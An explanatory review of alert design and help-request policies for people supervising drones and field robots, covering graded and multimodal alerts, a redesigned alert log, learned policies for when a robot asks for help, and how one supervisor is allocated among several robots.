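Even a status display can push people towards a decision. The software marked slightly wet runways, including Berlin's, in red. Pilots considered the wetness harmless but found the red hard to ignore, and one said it had made him look at Hanover instead. A supervisor may similarly treat a small drop in signal strength as an instruction to act if the screen marks it in red.

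### Graded alerts

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, so one that sounds whenever the chance of link loss passes 20% gives the supervisor the same signal at 21% and at 95%. A graded alert, often called a likelihood alarm, has two or more levels, such as "link may drop" from 20% to 60% and "link will probably drop" above 60%.

The sensitive and cautious detectors from the discussion of lead time show what this adds. Suppose they are one detector with two thresholds:

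| | Alerts | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **On/off alarm, low threshold** | 590 | 95 | 16% |
| **Graded, strong level** | 179 | 80 | 45% |
| **Graded, weak level** | 411 | 15 | 4% |

The graded version splits the same 590 alerts into strong and weak. At 20 seconds a check, checking the strong alerts takes an hour and reveals 80 problems, while checking the weak ones takes well over two hours and reveals 15. A busy supervisor can check the strong alerts first and leave the weak ones for a quiet moment, whereas an on/off alarm gives no reason to check one alert before another. But if the supervisor learns to ignore the weak alerts completely, the graded version is no more useful than an on/off alarm set to the higher threshold.

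Most of the evidence on showing likelihood comes from studies of people using AI to make decisions. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which displaying the AI's confidence helped people accept good advice and reject bad advice. They add that this works only if the confidence is well calibrated, which is often hard. They also note that most research on AI recommendations uses simple, artificial tasks and people without expertise, so the size of the benefit for robot supervisors is uncertain.

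Likelihood is also different from severity. If there is a 5% chance of losing a drone for an hour, or a 95% chance of a three-minute delay, the expected delay is about three minutes in both cases. If both alerts appear in orange, the supervisor can't tell a small risk of a serious loss from a minor delay that is almost certain. A designer could use colour to show how soon the supervisor must act, and give the likelihood as a number.

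### Sound, sight or both

A supervisor studying one drone's camera may not see a message about another but still hear a tone. Sight and hearing may also draw on partly separate mental resources. *Investigation of Multiple Resource Theory Design Principles on Robot Teleoperation* (2021) applies this theory to robot operators and predicts that interfaces that divide information between the two senses have advantages over those using only one.

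In the most relevant experiment, 50 people answered requests from simulated robots that used sound, visual signals or both. The type of signal affected how well participants kept track of the mission. It mattered more for the higher levels of situation awareness than for simple perception, and more when each person supervised more robots. The results favoured combined signals. The signals were short and wordless, so the results support adding a tone to a visual alert but not necessarily reading the whole alert aloud.

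*The Ballad of the Bots* (2024) cites earlier work in which sound and visuals together also did better than either alone. The paper is about sonification, which turns data into sound, and describes it as little explored for controlling robots at a distance. For example, a tone could fall in pitch as drone 3's link weakened, which would convey the trend without words, but six such tones at once might be impossible to tell apart.

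Vibration is another option when the supervisor's eyes and ears are busy. Bragg and colleagues consider this approach promising and describe a simulator study that used vibration to convey the onset, location and severity of icing to 24 pilots. They also cite research showing that visual alerts on a crowded flight deck work best as a strip across the pilot's whole forward view. Vigeant-Langlois and Hansman found in an online experiment that pilots made better decisions about icing with graphical displays than with text, so drawing the ridge and the drone's path on the map may help.

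An alert can combine channels without putting everything in each of them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal Warnings Design for In-Vehicle Robots under Driving Safety Scenarios*, tested warnings from a dashboard robot with a screen for a face. In every version, the robot announced the speed limit and asked the driver to slow down, while its face looked frightened. One version added the target speed on the screen, and another opened with "Oops!" The version with neither addition was best for safety and workload.

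The same study found that speech at 345 words a minute, more than twice a normal English speaking rate, worked best. The researchers are based in China, so the figure may count Chinese characters. The robot's message was short and always about the driver's own speed. A supervisor who has to work out which of several drones a message is about would probably need slower speech.

### What people choose and what helps them

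Drone pilots want alerts that use several senses. In *Seeing, Hearing, Feeling* (Knieriemen, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025), 55 pilots described 154 critical situations, most often collisions. Eight other participants with flying experience then used paper, sample sounds and a vibrating watch to design alerts for a control room with nine drones. Each designed alerts for four situations, including a drone drifting out of radio range in a strong wind.

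All 32 designs used visuals and sound, and 22 also used vibration. Colours and icons were the most common visual elements, while beeps were slightly more common than spoken messages. Participants often put a quick signal, such as a beep or a coloured frame, before the details. All eight participants wanted stronger signals for more critical situations. One suggested adding vibration after about ten seconds, especially if the operator had missed the sound and text. In the case of drone 3, that would leave 30 seconds.

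These designs are a good source of ideas, but nobody used them to supervise drones. Participants considered one problem at a time and never heard several alerts together, or a false alarm. Someone who likes a beep, a spoken message and a vibration when supervising one drone might find the same combination unbearable when supervising six.

People do not always perform best with the designs they prefer. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 17 of the 32 pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, yet the group that had only recommendations overlooked the traffic most often. Zhang and colleagues also cite studies in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they had to make their own decision before seeing its advice, but disliked working that way. In Lewis and colleagues' experiments, the full list of alarms frustrated people more than single alarms did, but they responded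 faster with it.

Preferences still matter, because a supervisor who hates a sound may switch it off. They are most useful for choosing between designs that work about equally well.

### Redesigning an alert log

Many alert displays are simply logs. This invented example covers six seconds with five drones:

| Time | Message |
|---|---|
| 14:02:06 | DRONE 3 SIGNAL −88 dBm |
| 14:02:07 | DRONE 5 WAYPOINT 12 REACHED |
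| 14:02:08 | DRONE 1 BATTERY 31% |
| 14:02:09 | DRONE 3 SIGNAL −90 dBm |
| 14:02:11 | DRONE 2 MODE SEARCH TO TRACK |
| 14:02:12 | DRONE 3 SIGNAL −91 dBm |

To find the urgent problem, the supervisor has to notice that three of the lines are about the same drone, see that its signal is weakening, and work out from the map that a ridge is about to block it.

Listing messages in order of arrival can work when they all call for the same response. *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) used such a list to warn people of hazards to 20 simulated robots. Each message gave grid coordinates for the user to mark on a map. The 31 participants kept more than half of their robots working in 94% of the tasks, but the study didn't compare the interface with any other, so the result doesn't show that order of arrival was the best choice.

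The drones in the log have different problems and different deadlines. A better display at 14:02:12 would have three rows:

| Act within | Alert | Details |
|---|---|---|
| **30 s** | Drone 3 will probably lose its link (7 in 10) | Ridge ahead. Climb 30 m or turn back |
| **As soon as possible** | Drone 2 is following a possible person | Camera image |
| **6 min** | Drone 1 must start its return | Battery 31% |

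The possible survivor comes before the battery because six minutes is enough time to deal with both. Drone 5's completed waypoint needs no action, so it moves to a history that the supervisor can open later. Each of the other changes has some evidence behind it, though not all of it is strong:

| Change | Finding behind it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One forecast replaces three signal readings | More people understood two events with brief explanations (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang) | Measured, but could be chance |
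| The alert also appears beside the drone on the map | People lost track when moving between map and panel (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang) | Participants' comments |
| Drone 2's alert includes a camera image | Five of seven experienced people accepted a false sighting (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang) | Problem measured, remedy untested |
| Drone 3's alert gives the cause and two options instead of one command | Wrong commands did more harm than wrong status information (Sarter and Schroeder) | Measured with pilots |
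| The forecast includes its likelihood | Showing confidence helped people judge AI advice (Zhang and colleagues) | Measured in other tasks, if well calibrated |
| Only the most urgent row is red | Pilots found red marks hard to ignore even when harmless (Zhang and colleagues) | Participants' comments |
| A short tone accompanies the most urgent row | Combined signals helped people keep track of several robots | Measured with 50 people |
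| All three alerts stay visible | People responded faster with a full list (Lewis and colleagues) | Measured with robot teams |

The display also has to change as events happen. If the supervisor orders drone 3 to climb, its row should show that the order was sent and stay on the screen until the signal recovers. If nobody acts and the link drops at 14:02:52, the row should change from a forecast to a reactive alert, "Drone 3 out of contact since 14:02:52", with the drone's last position and the place where it is expected to come back into range.

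## Can a robot learn when to ask for help?

A robot can use records of past missions to learn when asking for help is likely to be worthwhile. In a trial with 20 people, a robot explored more ground and sent fewer alerts when it used what it had learned than when it followed a fixed rule. But the trial involved only one robot and can't show whether the learned requests worked because they came earlier or because there were fewer.

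### Why fixed rules misfire

Many robots ask for help according to a fixed rule. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) compared their learned policy with such a rule. Under that rule, the robot sent an alert if it moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored no new area for 10 seconds.

Both triggers can go off when nothing is wrong. A robot that drives back through a known tunnel to reach an unexplored one may find nothing new for a minute, and a robot that has stopped may be planning a new route. The rule also doesn't depend on whether a person could help.

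A longer wait would avoid some needless alerts, but robots that really are stuck would lose more time. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, analyse a similar choice for software agents, which can search for a missing fact or ask a person for it. Their formula also fits a robot that is trying to free itself. Let p be the chance that the robot can free itself at all, and α the chance that any one attempt works if it can. After k failed attempts, the chance that the next one works is

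q(k) = p × α × (1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − p + p × (1 − α)ᵏ]

Suppose α is 0.5. In mud, where p might be 0.6, the robot's first attempt has a 30% chance of success. The chance for the next attempt falls to 21% after one failure and 8% after three. On firm ground, where p might be 0.9, the next attempt still has a 26% chance after three failures. A robot on firm ground is therefore more likely to succeed after three failures than a robot in mud is after one, so no single waiting time suits both.

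### When help doesn't help

A better policy would ask for help only when the robot is unlikely to recover alone and a person's help is likely to work. The second condition matters because help is sometimes useless. For example, a supervisor can set a new waypoint to guide a robot around a rock, but that won't repair a broken track.

How much help improves the robot's performance also depends on who gives it. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people watch a simulated robot explore four tunnels. Participants could step in once per tunnel by placing a waypoint, and the researchers then ran the simulation forward to measure the effect. The robot explored more ground after help from experienced or intermediate participants than it did alone, but help from novices made no significant difference.

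The novices stepped in earliest, and they were about as confident as the experts (7.0 versus 6.8 out of 10). One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds before helping a stuck robot because it sometimes recovered on its own in that time. In one tunnel, the robot did better without human help.

Only five participants were experts. The reported test statistics also imply that the analysis treated each person's four missions as if they came from four different people, so the differences between groups are less certain than they appear.

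### What the robot observes and predicts

Jiang, Paris and colleagues used data from that study to train a policy, software that repeatedly chooses whether to carry on or ask for help. It receives maps of how hard the nearby ground is to cross, along with a sequence of recent readings of the robot's speed, its change in position, the area explored and the time since the last alert. The sequence lets it distinguish a robot that has been slowing down for some time from one that has only just paused.

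A neural network condenses these readings into a summary and uses it to make two predictions, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Autonomous progress** is how well the robot will explore if nobody helps. The training examples come from periods when the robot chose its own route, and exclude those when it was following a person's waypoint.
- **Helpfulness** is how well the robot will explore after a person steps in. The training examples come from the area it gained after past interventions.

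The two predictions influence alerts only indirectly. Learning to make them forces the network to keep information about recovery and human help in its summary. A separate output uses the same summary to estimate the value of asking for help and of carrying on, and the robot takes the action with the higher value.

A robot that was about to drive on anyway will also gain ground after an intervention, so helpfulness in this sense can differ from benefit. To measure the benefit, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 moments in a simulator, with and without human help. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help (margin of error about ±1.3).

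### Learning from old missions

In reinforcement learning, software learns which actions lead to the most reward over time, usually by trial and error. This would be slow and annoying for a supervisor, who would have to answer thousands of badly timed requests. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this by using only recorded missions.

The software estimates the value of each action by adding up the rewards that follow it. Later rewards count for less:

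value of an action now ≈ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ × (best value n steps later)

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a robot has paused and, judging from the records, will probably make no progress for two steps (−1 each) and then move again (+1). Its best value after that is 5. If γ is 0.9, carrying on is worth −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 × 5 ≈ 2.6. The robot should ask for help only if asking is worth more than that.

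If a robot in the records never asked for help on a steep slope, software learning from those records could greatly overestimate the value of asking there, and it couldn't test that estimate by trying it. Jiang and colleagues used Conservative Q-Learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that the records don't support.

The reward has these components:

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
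| The robot explores new ground in this step | +1 |
| The robot explores nothing new in this step | −1 |
| It asks, a person steps in and progress follows | 1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−area gained)) |
| It asks, a person steps in and no progress follows | −1 |
| It asks, nobody steps in and it makes progress alone | −1 |
| It asks, nobody steps in and it stays stuck | +1 |

The reward for successful help starts at about 6 for the smallest gain and can't exceed 11. If the area is in square metres, a gain of 5 square metres earns 10.9, so a much larger gain earns almost no extra reward.

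A bigger weakness is that the reward doesn't subtract what the robot would have achieved alone. A robot that moves on without help earns 1 for that step, but it earns at least 6 if it asks first and a person places a waypoint before it moves on. This reward alone would encourage needless requests, yet the trained policy mostly asked when its prediction of autonomous progress was low. The training data may explain this, because people seldom have reason to help a robot that is doing well, and the method lowers the value of actions that are rare in the data.

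The data came from 134 simulated missions, which the researchers extended with simulated interventions and cut into more than 99,000 short sequences. Sequences from the same mission resemble one another, so the policy saw much less variety than it would have in 99,000 independent sequences. The people in the original study also stepped in when they chose to, without receiving requests, so their records don't include how a supervisor responds to being asked.

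### Does learning beat simpler methods?

Jiang and colleagues first compared the learned policy with alternatives in simulation, on maps it had not seen. One alternative was a simple rule that asked for help whenever predicted autonomous progress was below 0.2 and predicted helpfulness was above 0.2. Another was a contextual bandit, a simpler learner that chooses an action for the current situation without planning ahead. Simulated users, modelled on the participants in the earlier study, supplied the help.

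| | Fixed rule | Rule using the two predictions | Contextual bandit | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Area explored, expert help** | 199 m² | 219 m² | 224 m² | 232 m² |
| **Area explored, novice help** | 190 m² | 205 m² | 206 m² | 217 m² |
| **Recovery time, expert help** | 71 s | 44 s | 39 s | 29 s |
| **Recovery time, novice help** | 101 s | 64 s | 57 s | 41 s |

The learned policy did best on every measure, but much of its advantage over the fixed rule came from taking the situation into account. The contextual bandit, which also does this, achieved about three-quarters of the learned policy's gain in area over the fixed rule with expert help and three-fifths with novice help.

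Without the two predictions, the learned policy explored 220 square metres with expert help and 199 with novice help, slightly less than the contextual bandit. With novice help, adding only the prediction of autonomous progress raised the area to 216 square metres, almost as much as adding both. Most of the predictions' benefit with novice help therefore seems to have come from knowing when to leave the robot alone.

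The simulated users always answered immediately. A real supervisor might answer a minute later, by which time the robot could have freed itself or got into worse trouble. The simulation also tested the policy on new maps but not on new people, because the simulated users came from the same study as the training data.

### Twenty people and a real robot

The physical trial addressed both limitations. Twenty people, mostly novices, supervised a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, as it explored an outdoor area. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with the fixed rule and one with the learned policy. They also had to check images of objects Spot had detected, so they couldn't watch the robot all the time.

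| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Area explored** | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| **Alerts** | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| **Alerts that led to help and then progress** | None | 47% | 63% |
| **Workload (NASA-TLX)** | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| **Trust in the robot** | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |
| **Rated usefulness of alerts** | None | 5.21 | 5.29 |

With the learned policy, the robot explored 14% more ground than with the fixed rule, and people received fewer alerts and reported less workload. These three differences were statistically significant, but the differences in trust and usefulness were not. The robot also recovered three seconds sooner after an alert, though that could be chance.

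Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate of eight successful and nine unsuccessful alerts per session under the fixed rule, compared with seven and four under the learned policy. Most of the reduction was therefore in unsuccessful alerts.

A larger number of successful requests can't explain the extra ground covered. Each success may have helped the robot more, or the robot may have benefited from being left alone, since an unnecessary waypoint takes it off a route that was working. Counting how often people stepped in without an alert would help distinguish these explanations.

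Jiang and colleagues also report that progress per alert rose from 50 to 73 square metres. This adds little, because they divide all the ground explored in a session by the number of alerts. The figure would rise whenever alerts became rarer, even if the remaining alerts didn't help.

The trial also doesn't show whether the learned alerts were proactive. The fixed rule triggers an alert after the robot has stopped moving or stopped finding new ground. The learned policy can ask for help as soon as progress starts to slow, possibly before the robot gets stuck, but it can also ask afterwards. The logs don't allow a reliable comparison by type of failure, so we can't separate warnings before a stall from calls for help after one. If most of the learned requests came after the robot had stopped, the trial would be evidence for better-chosen reactive alerts but would provide little evidence about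 prediction.

To find out, researchers could record when each stall began and compare the requests made before it with those made after. They could also test the contextual bandit and a fixed rule with a longer wait. The physical trial included neither, so a much simpler system might have achieved a similar result. Experienced supervisors might also gain less, because those in the 27-person study were more inclined to step in without a request.

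### Why people might trust a simple rule as much

The lack of a clear difference in trust scores is less surprising given that the questionnaire measured trust in the robot, not in its alerts, and that the same software drove the robot in all three sessions. With 20 people, the trial could also have missed a modest difference.

Even so, a fixed rule has the advantage of being predictable. Participants judged whether the robot needed help mainly by whether it had stopped, slowed down or retraced its path. The fixed rule uses similar signs, so its alerts make sense even when they are unnecessary. The learned policy may send an alert about a robot that is still moving or send none about a stationary one, and the supervisor can't see why. Jiang and colleagues suggest much the same reason for the slightly higher trust in the fixed rule.

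The absence of an alert also becomes harder to interpret. With the fixed rule, it means the robot has moved and found new ground within the past few seconds. With the learned policy, it could mean that the robot will probably recover, or that it won't and a person probably couldn't help. A supervisor who assumes the robot will recover may plan for an hour without accounting for a disabled robot. A display could prevent this by quietly labeling every stopped robot, for example "stopped for 40 seconds, likely to recover", and using alerts only for requests for help.

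### Other reasons to ask

A robot could also ask for help when it is unsure what to do. Igbinedion and Karaman (2023), in *Learning When to Ask for Help*, trained a simulated robot to request directions at such moments. It reached its goal in seven of ten test runs alone and in all ten with help from a person, who controlled 21% of the route. Ten runs are too few to rule out chance. Uncertainty is also an incomplete guide, because a robot can be confident but wrong, and a supervisor may know no more than the robot does. Cai, Peng and Zhou, in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, report that a learned criterion improved human takeover cost and learning efficiency by 40% over one based on uncertainty.

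A robot should ask for help when it makes a mistake it can't undo. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to recognise irreversible states, such as having pushed an object off a table. Their method needed about 100 human interventions in 3 million training steps.

A person can find the step at which a 1,000-step recording passed the point of no return in about ten checks instead of 1,000, because every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible. They check the middle, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. Xie and colleagues call the robot's requests for help proactive because nobody has to watch the robot, but a request made from an irreversible state comes after the problem has occurred.

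A further approach estimates how much a question will burden the person. Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, used a contextual bandit for a robot that feeds people who can't feed themselves. The robot has to choose how to pick up each piece of food, and it asks when

optimistic score of its second-best action − pessimistic score of its best action > w × predicted workload

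The weight w sets how much workload counts. Suppose the best action has an estimated success rate of 70% and the second-best 60%, each plus or minus 15 points. The left side is the top of the second-best action's range minus the bottom of the best action's range, or 0.75 − 0.55 = 0.20. The robot asks if the weighted workload is 0.15, but acts alone if recent questions have raised it to 0.25. This rule resembles the cost threshold for alerts, except that the threshold changes during the task.

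In a test with 19 people, the robot had a 26% higher success rate than one that never asked for help, and it added 47% less to their workload than one that always asked. But the participants had nothing else to do while they answered, so the result may not hold for a busy supervisor.

A busy person may not answer a robot's request for help. In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021), 140 people did timed tasks in a virtual office while a lost robot sometimes asked them for directions. They gave accurate help 29% of the time and ignored the robot 45% of the time. People helped less when they were busier, and busy people helped even less if the robot had asked often. When people had free time, the frequency of requests made no significant difference.

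The researchers planned the robot's requests using these patterns and an estimate of how helpful each person tends to be. Their robot performed 1.5 times as well as robots that ignored either the individual or the situation, and it asked less often and received more help. It also sometimes asked people it had little information about, to learn whether they would help. A policy that never did this could stop asking a novice after a few poor interventions and miss any later improvement.

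A supervisor is more likely to answer than a passer-by, because answering is part of the job. A robot still needs to predict both whether help will come, as Nanavati and colleagues do, and whether it will work, as Jiang and colleagues do. If help works 60% of the time and the supervisor answers 90% of requests in time, a request has a 54% chance of success. If the supervisor is on the radio and answers only half of requests in time, the chance falls to 30%.

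### When several robots want the same person

Jiang and colleagues leave teams of robots to future work. Their policy estimates how help would affect one robot, but not what other robots would lose while the supervisor is busy helping it. If four robots each ran a copy of the policy, they could all make reasonable requests at once, and some would have to wait.

One solution is to give each robot a score and send the supervisor to the robot with the highest one. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) does this and sets a minimum time for the supervisor to stay with a robot, which prevents constant switching. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) uses a score called the Whittle index, which is roughly how large a penalty for helping a robot would make it no longer worthwhile. In numerical simulations, this method came close to the best possible allocation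 without the enormous calculation needed to consider every combination of robots.

But Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking based on separate scores is always best. For example, suppose three robots each need one minute of help. Robot 1 has already stopped, which loses 3 square metres of searching a minute. Robots 2 and 3 can each work for two more minutes, after which each will lose 8 square metres a minute until its help is complete.

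| Robots that need help | Robot 1 goes first | Robot 1 goes last |
|---|---|---|
| **1 and 2** | 3 m² lost | 6 m² lost |
| **1 and 3** | 3 m² lost | 6 m² lost |
| **1, 2 and 3** | 11 m² lost | 9 m² lost |

Robot 1 should go before robot 2 or robot 3 if only one of them is waiting, but after both if both are waiting. Fixed scores can't produce this order, because a score that puts robot 1 ahead of robot 2 does so whether or not robot 3 is waiting.

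Wang and colleagues calculate exactly how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other by sharing one person, then use these figures to estimate the cost of each possible plan. In 864 artificial cases with three or four tasks, the average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible and 18% to 31% lower than with three common rules for deciding when to ask.

Their analysis also suggests that a robot with other work to do may benefit from asking for help earlier, because the supervisor can answer while the robot keeps working. It also suggests that a robot that solves its problem while waiting should withdraw its request so the supervisor can answer another one.

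These results concern software agents whose questions all take the same time and always get correct answers. In a robot team, a supervisor's help can fail, and some robots take much longer to rescue than others. The method also relies on a central controller that knows the state of every task, and a robot beyond radio range could not join or leave the queue.

Other recent systems focus on who should respond. In *ARMADA* (2025), a detector monitors several robots and the system assigns an idle operator to one that is failing. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) describes a method that also considers each operator's skills, past results and current workload. *HELP* (2026) splits the job between a person on site, who watches the robots and resets them, and a remote operator, who takes control when the on-site person or a predictive model identifies a robot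 that needs help. The remote operator does not have to monitor the robots constantly, but the second person must be close to them, which is rarely possible in a collapsed mine.
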